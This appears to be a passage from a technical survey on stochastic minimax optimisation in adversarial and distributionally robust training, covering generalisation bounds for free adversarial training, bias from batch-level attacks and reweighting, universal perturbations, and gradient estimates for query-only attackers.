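| Nonconvex, nonconcave | T^(q/(q+1))/n, q = cL | No bound |

In the first row, the two methods differ by roughly a factor of G/G_w when steps are small. The second row favours SGDA if r is less than κ/2. For κ = 100, r = 10, cL = 0.1 and T = n = 50,000, the expressions give about 0.006 for SGDA and 0.17 for the exact method. In the third row, the exact method has no bound because φ can have kinks. This is a limit of the proof technique and doesn't show that every such model generalises badly.

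The step sizes that give SGDA the better bound conflict with those that guarantee convergence. SGDA has the better bound only when its perturbation step is less than κ²/4 times its weight step, or 2,500 times for κ = 100. The convergence theorem of Lin and colleagues uses a ratio of 16(κ + 1)², or 163,216 for the same κ. No ratio satisfies both theorems, although the ratio of order κ that suffices for convergence near a solution could be small enough to keep SGDA's bound better.

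Steps of size c/t also shrink quickly. Over 50,000 updates, they add up to only about 11 times the first step, so a run with such steps may be stable largely because its weights hardly move.

In general convex-concave games, constant steps make the iterates spiral outward, as in the bilinear game, and SGDA's bound grows like (1 + a²L²)^(T/2)/n. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this exponential growth does occur for the loss w·(z − θ), where z is the data and θ the maximising variable. They contrast SGDA with the proximal point method, which moves at each iteration to the solution of the current game with an added penalty on the distance moved. Its gap grows at most linearly with T, and stopping at a suitable time leaves an excess loss of order 1/√n.

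Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, show that SGDA can match this rate with smaller steps. If a = 1/√T, the factor (1 + a²L²)^(T/2) is at most e^(L²/2) for any T. About n updates are enough for smooth losses. For nonsmooth losses, Lei and colleagues use about n² updates and steps proportional to T^(−3/4).

Lei and colleagues also dispute part of Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof, which assumes that the worst-case training loss is the average of separate worst-case losses. The assumption holds for per-example perturbations but not for minimax problems in general. They conclude that the proof covers only a weaker measure, in which the adversary must choose before seeing the random outcome of training. The objection therefore matters for generative adversarial networks but not for ordinary adversarial training.

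Lei and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer simultaneous updates to one-step alternating updates. Under the weaker measure, they prove a bound of order T^(q/(q+1))/n with q = cL for the alternating method too, where c/t now limits the sum of the two step sizes. They also tracked two runs of SGDA on neighbouring datasets for a classification task. The distance between the runs grew throughout training, and grew more with larger steps.

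### Experiments with Gaussian data and generated images

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested the convex-concave bounds on 1,000 samples of 50-dimensional Gaussian data, with steps of 0.02. In the bilinear game, SGDA's generalisation gap grew exponentially for 15,000 iterations, until the variables reached their maximum allowed length of 100. The gap then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. The proximal point method's gap stayed below 0.5 for all 20,000 iterations. With added curvature of μ = 0.1, the gap stayed bounded with both methods.

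They then trained generative adversarial networks on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. One version took one step for each player, and the other took 100 maximisation steps per minimisation step. With single steps, the estimated worst-case loss was similar on training and test images throughout 100,000 iterations. With 100 steps, a considerable gap appeared after 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000. The generated images differed less. Single-step training produced sharper-looking images on CIFAR-10 and comparable ones on CelebA.

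The 100-step version differed in learning rate as well as in the timing of its updates. It used a maximisation learning rate of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001, so the maximising network could move about 500 times as far per minimisation step. The result may also not apply to adversarial training, because that network is shared by all the data and can memorise the training images, whereas a perturbation specific to one image cannot transfer memorised information to another.

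### Measured gaps in free adversarial training

Cheng and colleagues test this more directly by comparing free training with training on finished attacks. Their version of free training replays each batch m times and draws new random perturbations for each batch instead of reusing the old ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent under projected gradient attacks, with ε = 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

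| Training | CIFAR-10 train | Test | Gap | Tiny-ImageNet train | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attacks | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 13.9 | 86.1 |
| One-step attacks | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 99.2 | 12.3 | 86.9 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 99.8 | 14.5 | 85.3 |
| Free, m = 6 | 58.8 | 47.2 | 11.6 | 96.2 | 14.4 | 81.8 |
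| Free, m = 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 44.5 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 39.5 | 16.8 | 22.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy is 44 points smaller for free training with m = 8 than for ten-step training. Most of the difference comes from a worse fit to the training data, since training accuracy is 39.5 points lower and test accuracy is only 4.5 points higher. With m = 2, the gap is 9.7 points, but test accuracy is far below that of ten-step training.

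The improvement in test accuracy with larger m seems real. Free training also did better against attacks that query the model without using its gradients and against attacks made for a different network, so it is unlikely to be merely hiding useful gradients from the attacker. On subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap for free training shrank faster with more data than the gap for ten-step training.

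Cheng and colleagues also made a free version of TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, with a limit on how much the attack could change each pixel, the free version reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but test accuracy also fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.8%. On CIFAR-100, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the attack's change, the free version raised test accuracy from 35.6% to 40.0%. A smaller gap therefore does not always bring better accuracy on new images.

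### Is simultaneity the cause?

The Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that simultaneous updates are not enough to reduce the gap. With m = 2 or 4, free training updates both variables together, yet its gap is within a point of the gap for ten-step training. The gap falls sharply only at m = 8 and 10, where the network no longer fits the training images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one-step attacks gave a gap of 15.6 points even though each attack finished before the weight update. Free training gave gaps of 10.0 to 16.7 points, and ten-step training gave a gap of 50.1.

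The theory does not isolate simultaneity either. Cheng and colleagues bound the gap of free training by a quantity of order T^(λ/(λ+1))/n for a fixed number of replays, where

λ = cL(1 + cL/m + s)^(m−1).

Here s measures how strongly one attack step responds to a small change in the weights or the perturbation. For one-step attacks, they prove a bound of the same form with λ = cL(1 + s), although that method is not simultaneous. For finished attacks, they assume an exact maximiser that can move across the whole allowed set after any change in the weights. The resulting bound is of order (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)) with λ = cL. It does not vanish as n grows if T grows in proportion to n.

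The same argument applies to an attack with K steps. If two runs start an attack at the same point with weights a distance d apart, their perturbations are at most ((1 + s)ᴷ − 1)d apart after K steps. The weight update then gives a bound of the same form as the one for free training, with λ = cL(1 + s)ᴷ. Much of the theoretical difference between the methods therefore comes from comparing an exact attack with a finite one, rather than from the order of updates.

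These bounds are also too loose to predict the measured gaps. They require the length of the input gradient to stay above some minimum, because the direction of a very short gradient can change abruptly. In the CIFAR experiments, Cheng and colleagues found a minimum on the order of 0.001. With L = 1, cL = 0.1, m = 4 and attack steps of length 128/255, this makes λ about 13 million. The bound is then roughly the number of passes through the data, which is 50 here, although the theorem assumes the loss is at most 1. The theorem also covers only perturbations limited by Euclidean length, whereas the results in the table use per-pixel limits.

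### Early stopping as an alternative

Cheng and colleagues match the number of weight updates by giving free training 200/m passes through the data and the other methods 200. The amount of computation still differs, because each update in ten-step training takes eleven times as many backward passes as one in free training. Free training's better test accuracy at m = 8 is impressive given that it uses less computation, but 200 passes give ten-step training a long time to overfit.

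Stopping that run early may be a better remedy. For CIFAR-10 perturbations of Euclidean length up to 128/255, Cheng and colleagues report test accuracy of 65.6% for ten-step training and 66.2% for the best free version. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues reached 71.6% at the same limit, although differences in the network or the test attack may explain part of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues prove that early stopping, cyclic learning rates and weight averaging each make adversarial training more stable. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) extend the analysis to networks of agents that train together on convex losses. Their bound on the gap also grows with the number of training steps, and with the strength of the attack.

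Free training scores lower than multi-step training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which keeps each run's best checkpoint. So its advantage on new images seems to depend on comparing it with a multi-step run that has already overfitted.

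## One perturbation or one reweighting shared by the whole dataset

When each training image has its own perturbation, an attack on a small batch finds the same perturbations for those images as an attack on the whole dataset. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is one pattern that the attacker adds to every input, which suits someone who cannot compute a new perturbation for each image. In distributionally robust training, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and chooses how much weight each example, or each group of examples, has in the average loss. In both cases the attacker makes one choice for the whole dataset, so the maximum cannot move inside the average. Solving the attack exactly on each batch therefore still gives a biased gradient for the model's parameters.

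### An exact attack on a small batch

Suppose a model has one weight w, each data point z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attacker chooses one δ between −1 and 1 for the whole dataset. The loss is w·z·δ. It averages to zero over z for every δ, so the worst-case loss φ(w) and its gradient are 0 for every w.

Suppose the trainer now draws b data points and solves the attack on that batch. If z̄ is the batch mean, the best δ has the same sign as w·z̄, and the loss on the batch is |w| times |z̄|. On average this is |w| for b = 1, 0.5|w| for b = 2, 0.375|w| for b = 4 and about 0.8|w|/√b for large batches. With b = 4, the average weight gradient in the multi-step method therefore has size 0.375 and pulls w towards 0, although every w is equally good. This happens even though the attack is solved exactly, because the best δ for a batch fits random imbalances that cancel out over the full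 dataset.

The same overestimate can occur with any loss. Each batch maximum is at least the batch's loss under the perturbation that is worst for the whole dataset, so the average of the batch maxima is never below φ(w). This average equals the worst-case loss for per-example perturbations when the batch size b is 1, and it falls towards φ(w) as b grows. Such an upper bound can be a sensible training target. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) deliberately trains on a tight upper bound of the universal loss, and reports high robustness on image classification with a smaller drop in clean accuracy than standard adversarial training.

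### Using one batch for both steps

The one-step alternating method also fits δ to the batch, though less closely. An ascent step of size η moves the perturbation to δ + ηwz̄. On the same batch, the weight gradient is then

z̄(δ + ηwz̄) = z̄δ + ηwz̄².

Since z̄ averages 0 and z̄² averages 1/b, the weight gradient averages ηw/b instead of 0, provided δ stays within its limits. For η = 0.1, w = 1 and b = 4, the bias is 0.025. More ascent steps on the same batch increase the bias. Starting from δ = 0, ten steps raise it to 0.25, and twenty or more raise it to the maximum of 0.375. With per-example perturbations, extra steps usually reduce the bias.

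Drawing a fresh batch for the weight step removes the 0.025. The simultaneous method avoids it with a single batch because it computes both gradients before updating δ.

Computing the weight gradient on a fresh batch does not, in general, make the multi-step method unbiased for φ. A perturbation that is worst for one batch is usually not worst for the whole dataset, so its loss on fresh data averages at most φ(w), and the weight gradient has the same kind of error as after an unfinished attack. If the trainer also draws a new batch for every ascent step, the ascent maximizes the average loss over the whole dataset, and more steps again reduce this error.

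If the weights move first, reusing the batch biases the perturbation's gradient instead. A descent step of size a moves the weight to w − az̄δ, and on the same batch the perturbation's gradient averages −aδ/b rather than 0. This pulls the perturbation towards zero and weakens the attack. The next weight gradient uses a new batch, so it is still unbiased for the joint loss at the current perturbation.

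### Universal adversarial training

*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) uses this weights-first order. Earlier defences were slow to train because they generated a new universal perturbation in an inner loop after every weight update. Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation for the whole run. For each batch, they take a descent step on the weights and then a signed ascent step of size ε on the perturbation, so training takes twice as long as ordinary training. They also propose a simultaneous version, the forerunner of free adversarial training, which gets both gradients from one backward pass and adds almost no time to ordinary training.

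The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and under a universal attack. The CIFAR-10 results use a wide residual network and ε = 8, and the ImageNet results use AlexNet, an older and smaller network, and ε = 10. Both values of ε are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 56.4 | 3.9 |
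| Per-example attacks, 7 steps | 87.25 | 86.1 | not run | not run |
| Universal, alternating | 93.5 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| Universal, simultaneous | 93.5 | 86.1 | 48.4 | 28.3 |

Training on per-example attacks also protects against universal ones, because a per-example attacker could also choose a universal perturbation. But it lowers clean accuracy more than the alternating method does and takes about four times as much computation.

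The alternating method reuses each batch but outperforms the simultaneous one, by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 on ImageNet. Reuse bias is probably small at these batch sizes. In the one-weight example with a = 0.1 and δ = 1, it is below 0.001 for a batch of 128. The ImageNet result suggests that the order of updates matters more than Shafahi and colleagues expected. They expected little effect because universal perturbations hardly depend on the particular images, and they do not explain the difference.

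The attacker's step is biased in both versions. The sign of a batch gradient can be wrong on average even when the gradient is unbiased. Suppose one pixel's gradient is 10 on a tenth of the images and −1 on the rest. The average is 0.1, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value, but with one image per batch the signed step averages −0.8. Still, Shafahi and colleagues found that signed steps produced stronger attacks during training, and more robust networks, than plain gradient steps.

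As in free training, steps of size ε quickly override earlier ones, so the perturbation depends mainly on the last few batches. Shafahi and colleagues therefore call it "mini-batch universal".

When generating attacks on a fixed network, they also cap each image's loss at a constant. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap a perturbation could achieve a high average loss by making the network extremely wrong about a few images. The gradient of the capped loss is biased for the original average but unbiased for the capped average, which is closer to a count of misclassified images. On one ImageNet network, the capped attack was more successful than the uncapped one.

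### Reweighting examples

A shared attacker can also represent fairness concerns. Logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST can do much worse on some classes than on others, and Boţ and Böhm mention minimising the largest class loss as a remedy. This is the same as letting an attacker choose non-negative class weights that add up to 1. The weighted loss is linear in those weights, so the attacker's problem is concave, though not strongly concave.

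*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who reweight individual examples. One of its objectives, the conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. Here the attacker may give each of N examples a weight of at most 1/(αN). The other two objectives use the χ² divergence, which measures how far the weights are from uniform. One limits the divergence to ρ, and the other penalizes it with coefficient λ.

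Solving such a problem on a batch underestimates the worst-case loss, whereas solving for a shared perturbation on a batch overestimates it. The reweighting estimate is too low because the attacker cannot put weight on high-loss examples outside the batch. Suppose the loss is 1 on a tenth of the data and 0 on the rest, with α = 0.1. The worst tenth has an average loss of 1. A batch of one example gives 0.1 on average, since all the weight must go on that example. A batch of ten gives 0.65, the probability that it contains at least one example with loss 1, and a batch of 100 gives about 0.88.

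The sign of the bias also follows from another formula for the same quantity:

the minimum over t of t + (1/α) · the average of max(ℓ − t, 0),

where ℓ is the loss on an example and t is a threshold that all the examples share. Fitting t to each batch can only lower the result, because t minimises the expression. If the trainer instead treats t as one more variable and updates it along with the weights, the average is outside the nonlinear function, and a single random example gives an unbiased gradient. The worst-case number of gradients is then of order 1/(α²ε²) for an error of ε in the loss. Solving each batch can need fewer.

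The table gives Levy and colleagues' results for losses that are convex in the weights. It omits constants throughout and logarithms in the last two columns.

| Attacker's limit | Largest bias with a batch of n | Gradients for error ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fraction α | 1/√(αn) | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| χ² price λ | 1/(λn) | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| χ² limit ρ | √((1 + ρ) log n / n) | ρ/ε³ | ρ/ε² |

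The gradient counts in the table come from multilevel Monte Carlo estimates. Without further assumptions, fixed batches need more gradients. For the worst fraction α, the bias falls below ε only when the batch size n is of order 1/(αε²). Training then takes about 1/ε² updates, for a total of about 1/(αε⁴) gradients.

### Correcting the bias with occasional large batches

Multilevel Monte Carlo usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one, and uses the large ones to estimate how much the small ones are wrong. One estimate has four steps:

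1. Draw a level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, up to a maximum level that takes the remaining probability.
2. Draw 2ᴶn₀ examples, where n₀ is the smallest batch size.
3. Solve the reweighting on the whole batch and on each half, and subtract the average of the two half-batch gradients from the whole-batch gradient.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of level J, and add the gradient from the first n₀ examples.

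The division in step 4 makes each level contribute its full difference on average. In the example with α = 0.1, batches of 1, 2 and 4 give average losses of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.344. Applied to these losses with n₀ = 1 and two levels, the procedure gives an average estimate of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.154 = 0.344, the same as always drawing four examples. The estimate is unbiased for the objective at the largest batch size, but not for the worst-case loss. The largest batch can be huge because the trainer rarely draws it. With n₀ = 10 and ten levels, the average batch has 110 examples, but the estimate has the bias of a batch of 10,240.

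The correction increases the variance. For α = 0.01 and the same ten levels, the bound on the average squared gradient is about 70 times the bound for a single example, up to a constant factor. Levy and colleagues show that no such bound holds for the χ² constraint, so they optimise the χ² penalty instead and adjust λ during training. This explains the extra factor of 1/ε in the table. Whether a better method exists is an open question.

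In their experiments, accepting a small bias worked better than removing it. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. With small batches, bias made the training loss level off above its minimum, but the gap was usually very small with more than ten examples per batch. For the χ² penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss in 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes for the full dataset. Multilevel Monte Carlo is unbiased, so it did not level off in this way, but it did not come within 2% during the experiment. On the digits, batches of 50 came within 2% in 24 minutes, but batches of ten did not reach that level during the experiment.

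The batch objective differed from the true one by about as much as the theory predicts, but their minimisers were closer than Levy and colleagues expected. This is possible because the bias affects training only if it varies with w. A batch that underestimates the loss by the same amount at every w leaves the minimiser unchanged.

### Reweighting groups

Reweighting can also protect groups that the trainer has identified in advance. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) minimises the largest average loss among m groups. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, most photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. A classifier can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, with 56 of 4,795 training images.

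If every batch contains a fixed number of examples from each group, picking the worst group in the batch overestimates the worst-group loss on average. For example, if two groups both have an error rate of 0.5 and the batch has one example from each, the larger batch error averages 0.75. Rewriting the problem with a threshold helps for single examples but not for groups, because the nonlinear function is then applied to a group's average loss. If a group's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, then max(average loss − 0.5, 0) is 0, but using one random example gives 0.25 on average.

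Sagawa and colleagues therefore update the group weights gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a group g uniformly and an example from it. It multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a descent step on the model, scaled by the new q_g. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings.

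This is a one-step alternating method that uses the same example twice. With two groups of equal weight and η = 0.1, an example with loss 1 raises its group's weight from 0.5 to 0.525 before the descent step, while an example with loss 0 leaves it at 0.5. Hard examples therefore count about 5% more than easy ones in the same group, although the group objective weights them equally. The convergence proof relies on a theorem for simultaneous updates with unbiased gradients, so it does not strictly cover this reuse. The extra error should still be limited, because the bias is proportional to η and the theorem's step sizes shrink as 1/√T over T updates, which makes the extra error the same order as the theorem's bound.

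The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. The CelebA task is to predict hair colour, and the MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Ordinary, usual settings | Group, usual settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
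| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both methods classified nearly all the training examples in every group correctly, so the attacker had almost nothing to reweight, and group training brought little or no benefit on two of the datasets. Stopping early, or penalising large model weights much more strongly, forces trade-offs between groups, so the group weights matter. Sampling all groups equally often is a strong alternative on the image datasets. After tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group training. But on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7%.

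### When some bias lowers the cost

The bound of Sagawa and colleagues requires on the order of m² log m/ε² examples for convex losses, partly because the algorithm uses an unbiased estimate of the vector of group losses. When it observes only one of the m groups, it has to multiply the observed loss by m to keep the estimate unbiased, which makes the estimate very noisy.

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods that reduce the count to m log m/ε². One draws an example from every group at each iteration and updates the model and the group weights simultaneously, with unbiased gradients for both.

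The other method needs only one example per iteration. It draws group i with probability qᵢ, so the plain gradient of that example's loss is already an unbiased weight gradient. For the group weights, it estimates 1 minus the group's loss, with losses between 0 and 1, by

(1 − ℓ)/(qᵢ + γ) if it drew group i, and 0 otherwise.

With γ = 0 this would be unbiased, but a rarely drawn group would occasionally produce a very large value. If qᵢ = 0.01, setting γ = 0.01 lowers the largest possible value from 100 to 50 and makes the average half of what it should be. The bias makes rarely drawn groups look worse than they are, which raises their weights and leads the algorithm to sample them more often. Because γ shrinks as the planned number of iterations grows, the bias disappears as runs get longer.

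The biased method also has the better bound. Let D measure the size of the set of allowed weights and G the largest gradient. For DG = 10 and m = 100, the theorems of Zhang and colleagues require about 418,000/ε² examples for the unbiased method and 16,000/ε² for the biased one. The biased method's bound is of order (D²G² + m log m)/ε², which matches a lower bound listed in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

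Bias is more dangerous when it is accidental. Zhang and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof for a method that drew one example from each group and reused those examples for m iterations. The proof assumed that the examples always gave unbiased estimates of the current group losses. After two updates, however, the model's parameters depend on those examples through the group weights, so the estimates become biased. The proof's authors later changed the method.

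### Smoothing the maximum with entropy

Adding an entropy term, which rewards the attacker for spreading the weights evenly, makes the inner problem strongly concave. If the B groups have losses L₁, …, L_B, the attacker maximises the weighted loss plus 1/η times the entropy of the weights, and the maximum is

(1/η) log(exp(ηL₁) + … + exp(ηL_B)).

The best weights are proportional to exp(ηLᵢ). *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this formula to explain a method that gives harder groups of prompts more weight when training language models to reason. The smoothed loss exceeds the largest group loss by at most (log B)/η, which is 0.18 for six groups and η = 10. A larger η gives a closer approximation but less curvature. The same trade-off arises with a penalty on the size of perturbations.

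When the attacker reweights individual examples, the smoothed loss is (1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(ηℓ) over the dataset. Replacing this average with a batch average biases the estimate downwards, because the logarithm is concave. Suppose η = 1 and exp(ℓ) is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The true value is log 2, or 0.693, but the estimate averages 0.549 with batches of 1, 0.621 with batches of 2 and 0.659 with batches of 4. With one example per batch, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the trainer minimises the ordinary average loss and gains no robustness.

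Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the objective so that the average is outside the logarithm. For η = 1, they minimise

s − 1 + (1/ρ) · the average of log(1 + ρ·exp(ℓ − s))

over both the model's weights and an extra number s. A single example now gives an unbiased gradient, and no example can have more than 1/ρ times its normal weight. The new objective is slightly too low. In the example above, its minimum over s is 0.629 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.687 for ρ = 0.01.

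A smaller ρ therefore reduces the approximation error but allows larger and noisier gradients. For convex losses, the error bound after N updates has one term proportional to 1/(ρ√N) and another proportional to ρ. The best choice is ρ proportional to N^(−1/4), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. This bound is worse than the usual 1/ε² even with unbiased gradients, because the objective they are unbiased for has to change as the required accuracy increases.

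Another remedy keeps the original objective and uses larger batches as training proceeds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (Chen and Luss, 2018) shows that training can converge with gradients that are biased at every batch size, as long as they are consistent, meaning that large errors become unlikely as the batch grows. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance to the solution falls as 1/T after T updates, as it does with unbiased gradients. However, the theorem requires a relative error of order 1/T in every gradient. If errors shrink as one over the square root of the batch size, each batch needs on the order of T² examples, so achieving the same rate per update takes more data than with unbiased gradients.

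In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues apply entropy smoothing to per-example perturbations. They replace each maximum with the logarithm of an average over the allowed set and estimate that average from random perturbations, so the bias comes from sampling perturbations rather than data. If the smoothing decreases and the number of sampled perturbations grows at suitable rates, the errors vanish and training converges to critical points, even when the loss is not concave in the perturbation.

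For images, the number of samples could be enormous. If the loss is linear, with coefficients of equal magnitude for all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation drawn uniformly between −ε and ε typically changes the loss by about 1/96 as much as the worst perturbation does. A single signed gradient step finds the worst one exactly.

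## Attackers whose gradients must be estimated

A signed gradient step is far more efficient than random search, but it requires backpropagation through the model. Some attackers can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Others attack networks with random layers, or work with text, which they cannot change by small amounts. These attackers often have to estimate gradients, and their estimates may be unbiased for a function other than the one they want to maximise.

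### Two queries in place of a gradient

Suppose an attacker can query f at any x but cannot see inside it. The two-point estimate of the slope is

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

For f(x) = x³, the central difference (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h) equals 3x² + h², which exceeds the true slope, 3x², by h². At x = 1 with h = 0.1, the two queries return 1.331 and 0.729, so the estimate is 3.01 instead of 3.

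The two-point estimate, (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h), is an unbiased estimate of the slope of a smoothed function F, where F(x) is the average of f between x − h and x + h. Moving this interval slightly to the right adds values near f(x + h) and drops values near f(x − h), so the slope of F is exactly the two-point formula. For f(x) = x³ and h = 0.1, F(x) = x³ + h²x. The estimate at x = 1 is 3.01, which matches the slope of F but is biased for f, whose slope is 3.

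A smaller h reduces the bias but amplifies any noise in the answers. If each answer has an independent error of standard deviation s, the noise adds an error of standard deviation s/(√2·h) to the estimate. For s = 0.001, that is 0.007 at h = 0.1 and 0.7 at h = 0.001.

Images add the problem of dimension. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes how Chen and colleagues applied the formula in 2017, changing one pixel at a time. A full gradient for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries this way. The attacker can instead draw a random direction u of length 1 in all d dimensions and compute

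g = d · (f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h · u.

The factor d is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. The average of g is the gradient of f smoothed over a ball of radius h. Variance is usually a much bigger problem here than the bias from this smoothing. If the loss is nearly linear, the mean squared error of one estimate is d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, or 3,071 times for CIFAR-10. Averaging q directions divides this error by q.

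### Min-max training with query estimates

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, combined such estimates with the one-step alternating method. They used the difference f(x + hu) − f(x), which needs fewer queries when several directions share the same x. For x³, the estimate is 3.31 or 2.71, depending on the direction, and the average is again 3.01.

Their theorem assumes a strongly concave inner problem. After T updates with b examples and q directions per estimate, the squared stationarity measure is of order

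1/T + 1/b + d/q.

The last two terms do not shrink with longer training. Liu and colleagues call the remaining gap a convergence bias, but in the theorem it comes from the variance of the estimates, since a small enough h makes the smoothing error negligible. The bound is also very pessimistic. An ImageNet image has more than 65,536 values, so with the ten directions used in one of their experiments, d/q exceeds 6,500.

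In that experiment, the attacker was the minimising player and looked for one perturbation that would fool two ImageNet classifiers on two classes of images. The maximising player put more weight on the network and class that were hardest to attack. The attack with estimated gradients was only slightly weaker than one with exact gradients. Liu and colleagues also compared taking one ascent step on the weights with solving for the best weights exactly before each update. The one-step method was slower at first but ended with almost the same losses.

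They also attacked the training of a logistic regression model by adding the same perturbation to 15% of its training examples, estimating both players' gradients from queries. Test accuracy fell from 94% to below 70%, a drop comparable to that from an attack with exact gradients.

### Clipping, signs and random layers

In the earlier example, the gradient is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.1, but its sign averages −0.8. Clipping the gradient at 1 also gives an average of −0.8. For a threshold c between 1 and 10, the average is 0.1c − 0.9, so every threshold below 9 reverses the direction of the average step.

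This matters for defences that put random noise or randomly chosen layers inside a network, because the input gradient then changes from one pass to the next for the same image. Attackers usually average the gradient over many passes before each step. Suppose the 10 and −1 are the values of one pixel's gradient across the random layers. The table shows how often the averaged gradient is positive, which is the correct direction.

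| Passes averaged | Correct sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

The dip at 100 occurs because a single 10 is enough to make the average of ten passes positive, but it takes ten of them to make the average of 100 passes positive. The standard deviation of one gradient is 3.3, so it takes about 1,100 passes to make the noise in the average as small as the average itself. The order of operations also matters, because if an attacker takes the sign of each pass before averaging, the result approaches −0.8 as the number of passes grows.

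The loss to attack also depends on how a randomised network makes its predictions. If it predicts from a single random pass, the natural target is the average loss over passes, and one pass gives an unbiased gradient of that loss. If it instead averages its predicted probabilities over many passes, the target is the loss of the averaged prediction.

The average cross-entropy over passes and the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction can have opposite slopes. Suppose that on half of the passes the correct class has probability 0.1, and raising a pixel's value increases this probability at rate 0.1. On the other half the probability is 0.9, and raising the pixel's value decreases it at rate 0.3. The average cross-entropy then has slope −0.33 in that pixel, while the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction has slope +0.2, so an attacker should lower the value to increase the first loss but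 raise it to increase the second.

Estimating the second slope from a few passes is biased, because the averaged probability appears inside a logarithm. The estimate averages −0.33 with one pass, −0.07 with two and 0.10 with four. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* that such bias is usually of order 1/N for N samples. They study minimisation with Adagrad and RMSProp, two optimisers that adapt their step sizes to past gradients. A bias that shrinks during the run need not leave a floor on the error. In a least-squares test, a bias of n^(−1/4) at update n did not slow convergence. With a bias of 1/N, the attacker could match that level at update 10,000 by using ten passes. The result covers an attack on a fixed network, but not a game in which the network changes too.

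In training, a perturbation has to work for all draws of the random layers, just as a universal perturbation has to work for all images. Fitting the perturbation to one draw and computing the weight gradient on the same draw therefore causes the same overestimate as an exact attack on a small batch.

### When biased SGDA is as stable as unbiased SGDA

Zeng and colleagues ask how such biases affect stability, the property that limits how much a trained model depends on any one example. They consider simultaneous SGDA on smooth losses that are convex in the weights and concave in the adversary's variable. As in the stability proofs for unbiased methods, they compare two runs on datasets that differ in one example. With step size η, the distance between the runs after T updates is at most

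2η√(BT) + 4(√B′ + G/n)ηT.

B measures how much the gradient estimates in the two runs can differ even when the runs are at the same point. B′ measures the same for the biases, and G is an upper bound on the length of the surrogate gradients. As before, a constant bias contributes nothing. After T updates, a given difference in bias counts 2√T times as much as the same difference in the estimates, because the differences in bias can all point in the same direction. After 10,000 updates, that factor is 200.

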